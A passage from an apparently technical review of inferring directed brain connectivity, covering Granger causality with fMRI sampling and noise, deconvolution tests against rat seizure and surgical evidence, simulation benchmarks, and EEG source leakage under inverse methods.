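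x(t) = 0.9·x(t−1) + e(t)  
y(t) = 0.5·x(t−1) + u(t)

Here e and u are independent noise with variance 1. An analyst who records every step finds F(x→y) = 0.43 and F(y→x) = 0, which is correct.

If the scanner takes an image every 2 seconds, the analyst sees only every twentieth step. The latest available value of x is then x(t−20), 19 steps before the value that acts on y. Over those steps its influence shrinks to 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135 of its original size, so the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.135 ≈ 0.07, and F(x→y) falls to about 0.006. A standard test at the 5% level would need about 1,400 images, or more than 45 minutes of scanning, to detect an arrow this weak four times out of five.

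The images still show a strong relation between x and y, but not its direction. Values of x and y in the same image have a correlation of 0.68 because both depend on the value of x 0.1 seconds earlier. Solo shows that sampling cannot create a false relation in a broader measure that also counts relations within the same image. Barnett and Seth object that this measure cannot generally separate the directed part from the simultaneous part, so it doesn't help an analyst who wants to know the direction of influence.

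Barnett and Seth also worked out a continuous-time model in which one signal drives another after 30 milliseconds. F was largest when the sampling interval was slightly longer than this delay. It fell exponentially at longer intervals, so it would be very small at an interval of 2 seconds. Faster sampling didn't always help, because with some settings F almost vanished at intervals between 15 and 30 milliseconds.

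Sampling created no false reverse arrow in their model, and it creates none between x and y above. When two signals drive each other, the results can be much worse. In one of Solo's examples, F was 0.02 in one direction and 2.94 in the other, and keeping only every tenth step changed these to 0.31 and 0.37. In another, keeping only every twentieth step changed two nearly equal influences of 1.49 and 1.69 to 0.02 and 0.21. Solo built these examples to show what can happen, so we can't use them to estimate how often it happens in brains. They do show that an analyst cannot infer the true pattern from the sampled one.

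Knowing the blood response doesn't solve this problem. *Variational Bayesian causal connectivity analysis for fMRI* (2014) tested a method that is unaffected by regional differences in the HRF if it receives each region's true HRF. After slow sampling, it could still infer an influence in the wrong direction. The difficulty may lie more in the regression than in the assumption that causes precede effects. In *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality*, Friston (2011) says his reservations were about the autoregressive models behind the Granger test, not about temporal precedence. In the example, x still acts before y, but a regression on values 2 seconds apart has no term for a lag of 0.1 seconds.

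### How noise creates a reverse arrow

If we again record every 0.1 seconds but add noise only to the recording of x, the past of that recording shows imperfectly what x was doing. Because y depends on x, the past of y provides a second reading of x with different errors. The two readings together predict the next recorded value of x better than the first alone, so F(y→x) rises above 0 even though y has no effect on x. Noise on y alone would only weaken the true arrow from x to y, because the past of x would still contain everything useful for predicting x.

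The table gives F for the same two equations under different recording conditions. The variance of x itself is about 5.3.

| Sampling interval | Variance of noise on x | F(x→y), true arrow | F(y→x), false arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 1 | 0.29 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 s | 5 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 s | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 2 s | 1 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

A ten-minute recording at this rate contains 6,000 steps, so a false arrow with an F of only 0.004 would usually be significant in a standard test. Faster scanning therefore makes both true and false arrows easier to detect.

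The minimum-phase theorem doesn't rule out a false arrow here, because the scanner adds noise after the blood response has filtered the neural signal. Deconvolution doesn't remove the false arrow either, because it leaves the signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency unchanged.

### Whether an arrow exists, and whether it gets stronger

Wen and colleagues accept that a significance test on fMRI data can produce an arrow where none exists. They ask whether F computed from the fMRI signal rises when F between the neurons rises. This is enough for many experiments, because they compare the same connection under different conditions, such as with and without attention.

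Wen and colleagues simulated neural activity in two regions, in steps of 50 milliseconds. In each of 100 experiments, one region drove the other at ten different strengths. Convolving the neural signals with the HRF alone left F almost unchanged, and F stayed at zero in the opposite direction, as the theorem predicts. They then sampled the signal every 2 seconds and added 20% noise. This reduced F in the true direction and produced a false F in the opposite direction. The fMRI F in the true direction still tended to increase with the neural F, and the correlation was significant in 95% of experiments. The fMRI F in the opposite direction correlated significantly with the neural F in only 1% of experiments.

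This is partly because the blood response spreads each neural event over several seconds, so more of the relation remains between images than in the example of x and y, which left out the blood response.

The results were weaker when the regions drove each other, which Wen and colleagues consider closer to a real brain. The method then detected the correct trend in 50% of cases. Giving the two regions different HRF delays, with a typical difference of 0.8 seconds, reduced detection to 27.5% and raised the rate of false trends to 8%. Shifting the signals to cancel the known delays raised detection to 37% and lowered the rate of false trends to 2%. Correcting the blood response helped even in a study meant to defend Granger causality on fMRI, but the correction assumed that the analyst could measure the delays.

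Some applied studies rely on both arguments. *Brain resting‐state networks in adolescents with high‐functioning autism* (2018) cites Seth and colleagues to set aside differences in the HRF. It then says that its 2-second sampling interval is not a significant limitation, because the study looks at changes in Granger causality and not at the true pattern of connections. The simulations by Wen and colleagues only partly support this, because each experiment varied only the strength of the connections. In real data the noise may change as well. In the table, raising the noise variance from 1 to 5 halves the F of the true arrow, although the connection stays just as strong.

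## Has fMRI deconvolution recovered causes known by other means?

In the simulations of Wen and colleagues, correcting for delays in the blood response helped because the researchers had set those delays themselves. Nobody knows the delays in a living brain, and testing the correction there requires separate evidence of what drives what, such as recordings from implanted electrodes, stimulation of chosen neurons or the outcome of surgery. Few studies have obtained such evidence.

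### Rats whose seizures start in a known place

The best-known test, reported in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI* (David, Guillemain and colleagues, 2008), used a strain of rats with absence seizures, in which the animal stops moving while its brain produces rhythmic spike-and-wave discharges. A seizure lasts about 20 seconds, and a resting rat has roughly one a minute. Earlier recordings had traced the start of these seizures to the part of the somatosensory cortex that handles touch around the mouth. The paper also cites unpublished work in which silencing this area with a drug suppressed the seizures, so the evidence that the area drives them includes an intervention as well as timing.

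The team scanned six rats while recording EEG from the skull. Anaesthesia suppresses these seizures, so they kept the rats conscious but paralysed, and gave them strong painkillers. The scanner took an image every three seconds. The team also injected an iron compound that made the images sensitive to blood volume, so strictly speaking the experiment did not test the BOLD signal.

The analysis covered the somatosensory cortex, the thalamus and the striatum, a deep structure involved in controlling movement. In five other rats, the researchers implanted electrodes in the same three regions and analysed 72 seizures. On average, the spike in the cortex peaked 5.5 milliseconds before the one in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the one in the striatum. In one of the five rats, the spike in the thalamus came first, by 2.2 milliseconds. The researchers also measured whether the state of one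 signal determined the state of another. By this measure too, the cortex drove both other regions, while neither the striatum nor the thalamus consistently drove the other.

For the fMRI signals, David and colleagues computed the Granger measure F in both directions for each pair of regions and took the difference. They tested whether the difference was significant against 999 artificial datasets, made by shifting each region's signal by a random amount of time. The table compares the group results with the electrode recordings.

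| Pair of regions | Raw fMRI | Deconvolved fMRI | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum | Striatum drives: 0.047 (p < 0.001) | Cortex drives: 0.017 (p = 0.038) | Cortex drives |
| Cortex and thalamus | No clear direction: 0.000 (p = 0.47) | Cortex drives: 0.032 (p = 0.002) | Cortex drives |
| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum drives: 0.011 (p = 0.023) | Striatum drives: 0.010 (p = 0.046) | No clear direction |

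Without deconvolution, an analyst would have named the striatum as the source of the seizures. Deconvolution corrected this error, but it left an arrow from the striatum to the thalamus that the electrode recordings did not confirm. The results also varied between animals, and in individual rats many pairs of regions had no significant direction.

The raw signals were misleading because the region that started the seizures had the slowest blood response. The response's half-width was 21 seconds there, compared with 7 seconds in the thalamus and 8.5 seconds in the striatum. The researchers attribute most of the difference to γ, the constant in the balloon equations that sets how strongly raised blood flow suppresses the signal that widens the vessels. They estimated γ at 0.04 in the cortex, 0.12 in the thalamus and 0.09 in the striatum.

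David and colleagues also used DCM to compare 15 graphs, five for each possible driver. In each graph, influence flowed one way from the driver to the other two regions, directly or through one another. Across the group of six rats, the graphs with the cortex as driver had the most evidence, although the single best graph led mainly because of one rat. In two rats, the best graph had the striatum as driver, but in one of them its lead was too small to count as strong evidence. When the researchers pooled the five graphs for each driver, the cortex had the most evidence in every rat.

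### How far the rat result reaches

A scanner that takes an image every three seconds cannot resolve a lead of 5.5 milliseconds. DCM instead estimated that activity rose in the cortex about 1.5 seconds before it rose in the other two regions. Earlier electrode recordings had found that seizures take about that long to spread from the cortex. David and colleagues therefore interpret the connections as showing how changes in the strength of the EEG signal pass between regions. The recovered activity changes far too slowly to reproduce the discharges, which repeat seven to nine times a second, so the method found the right driver without recovering the neural signal in any detail. The test was also easier than most, because 1.5 seconds is 15 times the neural delay in the earlier example of areas A and B.

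The analysis also used seizure timing from the EEG. Friston, commenting on the experiment in 2009, pointed out that the researchers could deconvolve the fMRI signals because they knew from the EEG when the seizures occurred, and that ordinary fMRI studies have no such record. He did not consider this a problem for DCM, but in this experiment DCM received the timing too. The researchers took the input from the EEG, moved it 0.4 seconds earlier and fed it into the region treated as the driver in each graph. The comparison therefore tested which region could best pass on a seizure whose timing was already known, which is easier than finding the driver from fMRI alone.

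The choice of regions also favoured deconvolution. David and colleagues selected these three partly because their blood responses differed. The response in the cortex was abnormal, with a half-width two and a half to three times that of the other regions. By comparison, Rangaprakash and colleagues found an average difference of 13.5% in time to peak between regions of healthy human brains. The experiment is strong evidence that differences in blood response can reverse an inferred causal arrow and that correcting for them can restore it. But it used only 11 rats and had one known driver, so it doesn't show how often either happens in an ordinary study.

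### Stimulation and surgery

Optogenetics provides a more direct test. Researchers genetically alter chosen neurons so that light switches them on, then deliver the light through an optical fibre while scanning the animal. *Connecting the dots between cell populations, whole-brain activity, and behavior* (Beloate and Zhang, 2022) describes two uses of this technique to check causal models.

Ryali and colleagues (2016) stimulated the motor cortex, which raised the blood signal in the thalamus and the striatum. They analysed the scans with a state-space model, which, like DCM, separates hidden activity from the recorded signal. The results supported the model's estimates of causal influence. Bernal-Casas and colleagues (2017) applied DCM to scans in which light activated one of two types of neuron in the striatum. The strongest connections in the fitted models matched the stimulated pathways.

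The researchers in these experiments triggered the activity themselves, so they know where it began, but they know less about the route it took. For example, the thalamus could respond to the motor cortex directly or through the striatum, and stimulating only the motor cortex cannot distinguish these routes. Both models also estimate the hidden activity and the connections together, so their success only indirectly supports deconvolving first and then inferring a graph.

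Light-driven activity may also produce a different blood response from natural activity. In an experiment described by Beloate and Zhang, Scott and Murphy blocked glutamate signalling in the sensorimotor cortex of rodents. This reduced the blood response to forepaw stimulation but not the response to light. A correction that works for light-driven activity therefore still needs testing on natural activity.

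Vaudano, Avanzini and colleagues (2013), in *Causality within the Epileptic Network*, tested DCM on data from a 27-year-old man with epilepsy. Before surgery, his doctors recorded EEG and fMRI together and found 142 brief epileptic discharges between seizures. The blood signal rose with these discharges in two main places on the left side of the brain, the frontal pole at the front and the dorsolateral frontal cortex further back and to the side. A structural scan had shown abnormal tissue at the frontal pole, so surgeons removed it, but the seizures came back three months later.

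The researchers then returned to the recordings from before the operation and compared four DCM graphs, two for each possible driver. The two graphs in which the dorsolateral region was the driver received almost all the probability (0.70 and 0.31 after rounding). Adding a third candidate region on the right side did not change the result. Electrodes implanted after the failed operation recorded 40 seizures, which began in the dorsolateral region.

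This agreement supports the DCM result, but the electrodes could not test the arrow between the two regions because surgeons had already removed one of the regions. The evidence about their order came from estimating the sources of the scalp EEG, which also depends on a correction. The estimate placed activity in the frontal pole about 30 milliseconds after activity in the dorsolateral region.

Like David and colleagues, Vaudano and colleagues took the timing of the discharges from the EEG. They chose their candidate graphs with the patient's history in mind. With two candidate drivers, a guess would have been right half the time. Removing the dorsolateral region might have shown which one was the driver, but the second operation could not go ahead because the patient reacted severely to the anaesthetic drugs.

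Researchers can also compare fMRI with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Bielczyk and colleagues cite a joint experiment by Mill and colleagues that gave promising results for Granger causality and for Bayes nets, a family of methods that infer graphs from statistical dependence. MEG measures timing much more precisely than fMRI, but it mixes signals from different sources, so it is a less direct standard than implanted electrodes.

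### Simulated networks

In a simulation every true connection is known, so researchers can score how well a method finds connections separately from how well it finds their direction. The standard test data come from the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim*, which Stephen Smith and colleagues at Oxford published in 2011. It contains 28 simulations, each with 50 simulated people.

Xu, Spreng and Doerschuk (2017), in *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity*, describe simulated data in which random neural activity spreads along known connections. The simulator generates this activity from a set of equations, converts each region's activity into a blood signal with a balloon model, and then adds noise. The four most typical simulations have 5, 10, 15 and 50 regions. They last ten minutes with an image every three seconds, and the timing of the blood response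 varies between regions with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds.

Several methods were good at finding which regions were connected, including partial correlation, which measures the correlation that remains between two regions after accounting for all the others. But a correlation is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which region influences the other. The FMRIB Analysis Group reports that methods based on time lags, such as Granger causality, performed very poorly.

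Direction was harder to recover. According to Xu and colleagues, Granger causality identified it no better than chance. Patel's tau, which ignores timing and infers direction from how often each region is active when the other is, did better than chance. The FMRIB Analysis Group calls it reasonably successful.

Granger causality did better in other simulations with easier conditions. Deshpande and Hu, in *Effect of HRF Spatial Variability*, report accuracies of up to 90% when noise was low, images came less than two seconds apart, the influences were strong and blood delays varied within the normal range. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* tests a method that looks for directed relationships within the same image instead of across time. When connected regions had blood responses 0.4 to 0.8 seconds apart, the method detected the true direction 72% to 77% of the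 time. With larger offsets, it missed more arrows but did not reverse more. Avoiding time lags may therefore handle slow blood responses better than an imperfect correction does, if the method's other assumptions hold.

Those assumptions can easily fail. For example, *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging* describes Wang, David, Hu and Deshpande's reanalysis of the epileptic rat experiment. Patel's tau did no better than chance on either the raw or the deconvolved signals, while DCM and Granger causality on deconvolved signals gave the correct direction for the group, which reverses the ranking from *NetSim*.

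The performance of Patel's tau depends on the test, even within *NetSim*. *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* scored methods on the 50-region simulation by how well they ranked true connections above absent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Patel's tau scored 0.55. A new method that models neural activity and the blood signal together scored 0.95, though it may have benefited from resembling the equations that produced the data.

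Jason Smith (not the Stephen Smith of *NetSim*), Chen and colleagues criticise the benchmark on related grounds in *Identifying effective connectivity parameters in simulated fMRI* (2013). They describe *NetSim* as DCM run in reverse and argue that a method will trivially fail on data that lack the kind of influence it was designed to find. They generated data from one equation that suited three methods, including a version of DCM and an autoregressive model of the kind behind Granger causality. All three identified connections better than chance.

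This defence of the methods is reasonable, but a researcher with a real scan does not know which kind of influence the brain contains, and so cannot choose the matching method in advance.

*NetSim* also makes direction easier to infer. Xu and colleagues note that all its influences are positive and run one way, and they built both facts into their method when they tested it on these data. For each pair of regions, they kept the stronger of the two possible arrows and deleted the other. Friston points out that real brain areas generally influence each other in both directions, so deleting one arrow from each pair would remove many true connections. *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* uses the same simulator with feedback loops, and with networks taken from macaque brain wiring.

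In *NetSim*, inaccurately drawn regions damaged network estimates the most, because they mixed activity from different parts of the true network into one signal. The FMRIB Analysis Group calls the effect extremely damaging. Deconvolution cannot repair this, because it works on regional signals that are already mixed.

### Comparing fMRI with the wiring of the macaque brain

Anatomists can trace the brain's wiring in animals by injecting a substance that nerve fibres absorb and carry back to their cell bodies. Labelled cells in another region show that it sends fibres to the injection site. *In vivo cartography of state-dependent signal flow hierarchy* (Oh, Ann and colleagues, 2025) used such data to test nine methods for inferring directed connections between 40 regions of cortex from fMRI scans of 19 anaesthetised macaques. For each injected region, the tracing data give the share of labelled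 cells in every other region.

Oh and colleagues also combined the nine methods into a weighted sum. They used nine of the macaques to choose the weights that made the sum best match the tracing data, then tested it on the other ten. The sum reached a median correlation of 0.60 with the tracing data, compared with 0.52 for the best single method. Both halves of the test used the same tracing data, so the result shows that the weights carry over to new animals, but not that they would work for connections not used to choose them.

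These correlations are also weaker evidence about direction than they seem. Suppose a method correctly estimated the average strength of the two connections between every pair of regions, but gave no information about which was stronger. If the strengths in the two directions were unrelated, the method's map would still have a correlation of √½, or about 0.71, with the true one. If strong connections tended to run both ways, the correlation would be higher. A score of 0.60 is therefore possible with no information about direction. Oh and colleagues also scored the strongest 15% and 30% of connections as present or absent, and the combination again did best. That score penalises false arrows, but it too doesn't separate detecting a connection from identifying its direction.

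The researchers then deconvolved the scans with the blind method of Wu and colleagues and repeated the analysis. Eight of the nine methods produced similar maps before and after, with correlations above 0.8, and the correlation for the combination was 0.91. The results of the ninth, multivariate Granger causality, changed so much that Oh and colleagues dropped it. Most of the remaining methods, including the combination, matched the tracing data better without deconvolution. The team therefore used raw BOLD signals for the rest of the study and concluded that differences in blood response may matter little for maps of the whole cortex.

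The conclusion may be right for maps of connection strength, but it does not apply to the direction of individual arrows. Six of the nine methods make little or no use of the order of events, so correcting the timing should not affect them much. Only the results from Granger causality, which relies heavily on timing, changed.

We also can't tell whether the deconvolved signals were closer to the true neural activity, because nobody recorded the neurons in these animals. Blind deconvolution may have added more error than it removed. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which deconvolution made it harder to recover a system's dynamics. In the rats, by contrast, deconvolution had more to correct because the regional differences were very large, and it had better information to work with because the EEG supplied the timing.

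### Why wiring is an imperfect standard

Anatomical tracing shows whether fibres connect two regions and roughly how many there are, but not how strongly the receiving region responds or whether its activity rises or falls. The shares in the tracing data cannot be negative, so they could not be used to test the negative influences in Oh and colleagues' maps. Wiring also stays much the same from minute to minute, while functional influence can change with anaesthesia, attention or the task.

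Beloate and Zhang describe an optogenetic experiment in which light activated dopamine neurons in the midbrain of rats. The blood signal rose in the regions that receive fibres from these neurons, but also in regions that receive few or none, probably through intermediate connections. In *Whole-brain opto-fMRI map of mouse VTA dopaminergic activation reflects structural projections*, Ioanas, Saab and Rudin (2022) mapped the response to activating the same type of neuron in mice. They found that it matched the distribution of the neurons' fibres more closely, with small but significant deviations.

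The match was poorer for neurons that release serotonin. Activating them mostly reduced blood volume in the regions they project to, and the distribution of serotonin receptors predicted the response much better than the anatomical connections did. Stimulation frequency can also change the sign of a pathway's effect. Low-frequency stimulation of the fibres from the thalamus to part of the frontal cortex reduced activity across both sides of the brain, while high-frequency stimulation increased it widely on the stimulated side.

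A method could therefore disagree with the tracing data because it correctly detected an influence that wiring alone does not reveal. It could also agree with the data and still be wrong about the effects of stimulating a region. Tracing is most useful for ruling out direct connections, and much less useful for judging the strength of influences.

### Arrows that follow the blood

Leaving the blood response in the data is also risky. Webb and colleagues, for example, found Granger arrows running from arteries towards veins. They tested about 1.9 million pairs of regions and found a significant direction in 26,602. When they split the sample in half, all but four of these arrows pointed the same way in both halves.

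Webb and colleagues then found the same pattern in one man scanned 100 times over three weeks, both at rest and while he watched Bugs Bunny cartoons. It also appeared in a separate group of 80 people, imaged every 0.72 seconds at rest and during seven different tasks. Influences between neurons should change at least somewhat between lying still, moving and gambling, so a pattern that stays the same through all of these looks much more like an effect of the blood vessels.

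The researchers suggest that blood carries its oxygen level with it as it flows, so changes in oxygen reach different regions at different times, whatever the neurons are doing. Blood that drains from one region also passes later through veins near another, so the second region's signal partly repeats the first region's past, which is the pattern a Granger test is designed to detect.

If they are right, even a perfect HRF for each region would not remove the effect, because deconvolution assumes that each region's signal is a filtered copy of that region's own activity. Smith, Chen and colleagues make the same assumption in their equations, where activity in one region cannot affect the measurement of another. If blood carries a signal downstream, the measurements mix signals from different regions as well as delaying them, so an analyst who corrects each region separately is inverting the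 wrong forward model.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Webb and colleagues inferred it from the resemblance between the arrows and a map of blood vessels. The map came from other, mostly older people and showed only the large vessels. The researchers did not record neurons, and they acknowledge that regional differences in the HRF might explain some of the pattern.

### Does the BOLD signal rise when the brain works harder?

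Corrections for the blood response usually assume that the BOLD signal goes up when a region becomes more active. Epp and colleagues (2025) questioned this. They scanned 40 people who did mental arithmetic and a simple letter task, and estimated the brain's oxygen use from MRI measurements of blood flow, blood volume and oxygenation. In about 40% of the voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) with a significant BOLD response, oxygen use appeared to change in the opposite direction to the BOLD signal.

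The oxygen estimates are noisy, however, and noise alone can make their signs disagree with the BOLD signs. If the true change is a small increase, many estimates will be negative by chance. Huth (2026) simulated BOLD and oxygen signals that agreed perfectly, added moderate noise, and found opposite signs in about 40% of cases.

A 2026 reanalysis of the original data, with 38 of the 40 people, first reproduced the disagreement in about 35% of voxels. The researchers then tested whether each voxel's change in oxygen use differed reliably from zero. In 77.2% of voxels the change did not, so they could not robustly classify those voxels either way. Of all voxels, 17.4% showed BOLD and oxygen use changing in the same direction, and 5.4% in opposite directions.

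This undermines the claim that 40% of BOLD responses have the wrong sign. But the unclassified voxels may not behave normally, because the measurements were too uncertain to show whether their oxygen use rose or fell. With a larger study or a more precise measure of oxygen use, researchers could classify many of them.

Among the voxels that the researchers could classify, oxygen use usually changed in the same direction as BOLD when BOLD rose, but not when it fell. Where BOLD rose, oxygen use rose in 26.0% of voxels and fell in 0.4%. Where BOLD fell, oxygen use rose in 14.6% and fell in 1.7%, so about nine in ten of the classifiable negative responses went with higher oxygen use. Negative BOLD responses had also been hard to interpret in earlier studies that measured metabolism with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses radioactive tracers.

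Oxygen use is not a perfect measure of neural activity either. Beloate and Zhang describe an experiment on mice in which light activated astrocytes instead of neurons. The BOLD signal rose and the tissue used oxygen, but neuronal activity did not change.

How much a reversed sign damages a causal graph depends on the method. A constant reversal leaves the Granger measure unchanged, as any rescaling does, but it can turn excitation into inhibition in a model with signed connections. This might matter for the striatum in the rat experiment, where blood volume fell during seizures although the electrodes recorded spike-and-wave discharges. These discharges alternate between bursts and pauses, so they do not show whether the striatum's neurons were more or less active overall.

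## How does the head mix brain signals in EEG, and what can inversion recover?

Unlike fMRI, EEG preserves the timing of brain activity but mixes signals from different places. Current from an active patch of brain spreads through the whole head (volume conduction), and the poorly conducting skull smears the resulting voltage over a wide area of scalp. Leahy and Medani (2026), in *Exploring Brain Networks Using Noninvasive Electrophysiological Measurements*, warn that two electrodes can show strongly coupled rhythms because both detect the same source.

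### From brain currents to scalp voltages

For EEG, the forward model is a matrix equation:

v = Lj + noise

Here v lists the voltages at the electrodes at one moment, and j lists the strengths of the current sources at many locations in the brain. L is the lead field. Each column of L gives the voltages that one source of strength 1 would produce at all the electrodes, and each row shows how strongly one electrode picks up every source. The equation contains no time lags, so the voltages at any moment depend only on the currents at that moment.

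Researchers calculate L instead of measuring it. They divide an MRI scan of the head into tissues such as skull, scalp and grey matter, and give each an electrical conductivity. They then place a small current at one point in the model brain and solve for the voltage at every electrode, which gives one column of L. Boundary element models treat each tissue as uniform and need only the surfaces between tissues. Finite element models divide the whole head into small blocks, so they can include details such as current flowing more easily along nerve fibres than across them.

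The anatomy and the conductivities both introduce errors. Some studies have no MRI scan of the participant and use an average head model instead. Lahtinen and Koulouri (2026), in *Overview of Bayesian Solvers in EEG Distributed Source Models*, cite work in which replacing a spherical head model with a realistic one improved localisation by up to half a centimetre.

Even a perfect L would not let us determine the brain activity uniquely. In *A simulation framework for benchmarking EEG-based brain connectivity estimation methodologies*, Haufe and Ewald select 108 electrodes and 2,000 cortical locations from a detailed head model based on the averaged scans of 152 adults. If current at each location can flow only at right angles to the cortical surface, there are 2,000 unknown strengths and 108 measurements at each moment. At least 1,892 independent patterns of brain activity therefore produce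 no signal at the electrodes. Adding any of these patterns to one solution gives another that fits equally well. A longer recording doesn't help by itself, because each new moment adds another 2,000 unknowns and only 108 measurements.

The same ambiguity affects connections. *A Mathematical Framework for EEG Functional Connectivity* (Panachakel, 2026) points out that sources with different connectivity can produce identical connectivity between sensors, so sensor connectivity generally does not determine source connectivity.

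### Three sources and two electrodes

A small example shows what an inverse method has to do. Source 1 reaches only the first electrode, source 2 reaches only the second, and source 3 reaches both. The rows of L are therefore (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and without noise

v₁ = j₁ + j₃  
v₂ = j₂ + j₃

If source 3 alone is active with strength 1, both electrodes record 1. They would also record 1 if source 3 were silent and sources 1 and 2 each had strength 1. Any strengths of the form (t, t, 1 − t) for sources 1, 2 and 3 fit the recording perfectly.

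Minimum-norm estimation chooses the combination with the least total power, which is the sum of squared strengths. Here that sum is 2t² + (1 − t)², which is smallest when t = 1/3, so the estimates are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The largest estimate is for the active source, but the method also assigns activity to the two silent ones.

If the strength of source 3 varies over time as s(t), the estimates for sources 1 and 2 are both s(t)/3. These two estimates have a correlation of 1, although neither source is active.

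Leakage can also produce a negative correlation. Suppose source 3 is silent while sources 1 and 2 vary independently with equal variance. The estimates for sources 1 and 2 are then ⅔j₁ − ⅓j₂ and ⅔j₂ − ⅓j₁. These estimates have a correlation of −0.8, although the real sources are uncorrelated.

With noise, the general minimum-norm formula is

ĵ = Wv, where W = Lᵀ(LLᵀ + λC)⁻¹

C is the covariance of the noise, and λ sets how strongly the estimate shrinks toward zero. With λ = 1 and independent noise of variance 1 at each electrode, the estimates in the first example shrink to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. As with the Wiener filter in fMRI, the extra term limits the effect of noise but does not restore the missing information. The estimate still assigns each of the two silent sources half as much activity as source 3.

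### The assumption behind each inverse method

Lahtinen and Koulouri express these choices as Bayesian priors. Minimum norm corresponds to a Gaussian prior that gives every source the same variance. This prior favours many weak sources over a few strong ones, so minimum-norm maps are blurred.

Minimum norm also favours shallow sources. Suppose one electrode picks up a shallow source with weight 1 and a deep source with weight 0.2. If only the deep source is active, with strength 5, the electrode records 1. Minimum norm then estimates 0.96 for the shallow source and 0.19 for the deep one, because a weak shallow current can produce the same voltage with much less power. Analysts can reduce this bias by penalising deep sources less or by dividing each estimate by its expected noise, but neither recovers the information that L removed.

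Sparse methods minimise the sum of absolute source strengths instead of the sum of their squares. Paradigm free mapping does the same over time in fMRI. This corresponds to a Laplace prior, which favours solutions with few active sources. In the example, the sum of absolute strengths is 1 + t for t between 0 and 1, so the minimum is at t = 0, which correctly recovers source 3 alone.

Dipole fitting makes the stronger assumption that a few point-like currents (dipoles) produced the recording. The analyst then searches for the positions, orientations and strengths that fit best. This can leave fewer unknowns than electrodes, but the answer depends on choosing the right number of dipoles.

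A beamformer calculates a separate filter for each location. Each filter passes activity from its location at full strength while minimizing its total output power. As *Towards a more robust non-invasive assessment of functional connectivity* explains, the analyst does not have to specify how many sources exist or where they are. However, beamforming assumes that different sources' activity is uncorrelated over time.

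The table shows each method's estimate from a recording in which both electrodes always show the same signal, with strength 1 and almost no noise.

| Method | Assumption | Estimates for sources 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | Total power is as small as possible | 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Sparse estimation | Few sources are active | 0, 0, 1 |
| Fit with one dipole | Exactly one point source is active | 0, 0, 1 |
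| Beamformer | Sources are uncorrelated over time | 0, 0, 1 |

Three of the methods are exactly right if source 3 produced the recording. But sources 1 and 2 together would produce the same recording and therefore the same estimates, so these three methods would assign all the activity to source 3, the only silent source.

The beamformer's assumption is a problem for studies of connectivity, which look for sources with related activity. Suppose source 3 is silent, and sources 1 and 2 each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. To minimise power, the filter for source 1 subtracts half of the signal at the second electrode, and the filter for source 2 subtracts half of the signal at the first. The two estimates then have a correlation of −0.5, so the beamformer has reversed the sign of the real correlation. *Source Activity Correlation Effects on LCMV Beamformers in a Realistic Measurement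 Environment* (Belardinelli, Ortiz and Braun, 2012) also describes proofs and simulations in which correlated sources make a beamformer put activity in the wrong place.

### The resolution matrix and source leakage

For any linear method, substituting the forward equation into ĵ = Wv gives

ĵ = Rj + W·noise, where R = WL

R is the resolution matrix, which describes how the true sources combine to form each estimate. For the noise-free minimum-norm method in the example, it is:

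| | True source 1 | True source 2 | True source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Estimate 2 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Estimate 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A column shows where one source's activity ends up, which is called its point spread. A row shows which sources contribute to one estimate, which is called its cross-talk. The off-diagonal entries are source leakage. In a perfect inversion, they would all be 0 and the diagonal entries would be 1. *Adaptive cortical parcellations for source reconstructed EEG/MEG connectomes* notes that this would be possible with as many sensors as sources and no noise.

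The diagonal of R above adds up to 2, the number of electrodes. For this kind of minimum-norm estimate, the sum can never exceed the number of electrodes. With 108 electrodes and 2,000 sources, the average diagonal entry is therefore at most 0.054. On average, a source's estimate contains at most about 5% of that source's activity, and the rest of the estimate comes from other sources.

*Spatial fidelity of MEG/EEG source estimates* reports that minimum-norm leakage is strongest within a brain region, then within a lobe, then within a hemisphere. It also finds considerable leakage between matching areas on the inner surfaces of the two hemispheres, which lie close together. An analyst could mistake this leakage for communication between the hemispheres.

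A method can locate a source correctly and still mix signals from other areas into its estimate of that source's activity. Hauk, Stenroos and Treder (2022), in *Towards an objective evaluation of EEG/MEG source estimation methods*, found that for some linear methods the point spread peaked exactly at the true source, but cross-talk was much further from ideal for every method they compared, especially deep in the cortex. Cross-talk matters more for a causal graph, because the analyst treats each estimated signal as if it came from one area.

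Some researchers compare two experimental conditions to cancel the leakage, but this can fail because the sources that leak can change in strength even if the matrix R stays the same. In the example of the two silent sources, suppose each estimate also contains independent noise of variance 1/9. If source 3 has variance 1, the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5. If source 3 doubles in amplitude during a task, the correlation rises to 0.8. The task then seems to have strengthened a connection between two areas that are inactive in both conditions.

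### Discarding coupling without a lag

Leakage from a single source reaches every estimate at the same moment, so it cannot produce a consistent lag between two estimates. Many researchers therefore measure only lagged coupling.

A rhythm's phase is its position in its cycle. For two rhythms at the same frequency, let Δ be the difference between their phases. The phase-locking value is the size of the average of the complex number e^(iΔ). It equals 1 if Δ never changes, even if Δ is always 0. The imaginary phase-locking value is the absolute value of the average of sin Δ. The two silent sources in the example always have Δ = 0, so their phase-locking value is 1 but their imaginary phase-locking value is 0. Imaginary coherence is similar but gives more weight to moments when the signals are strong.

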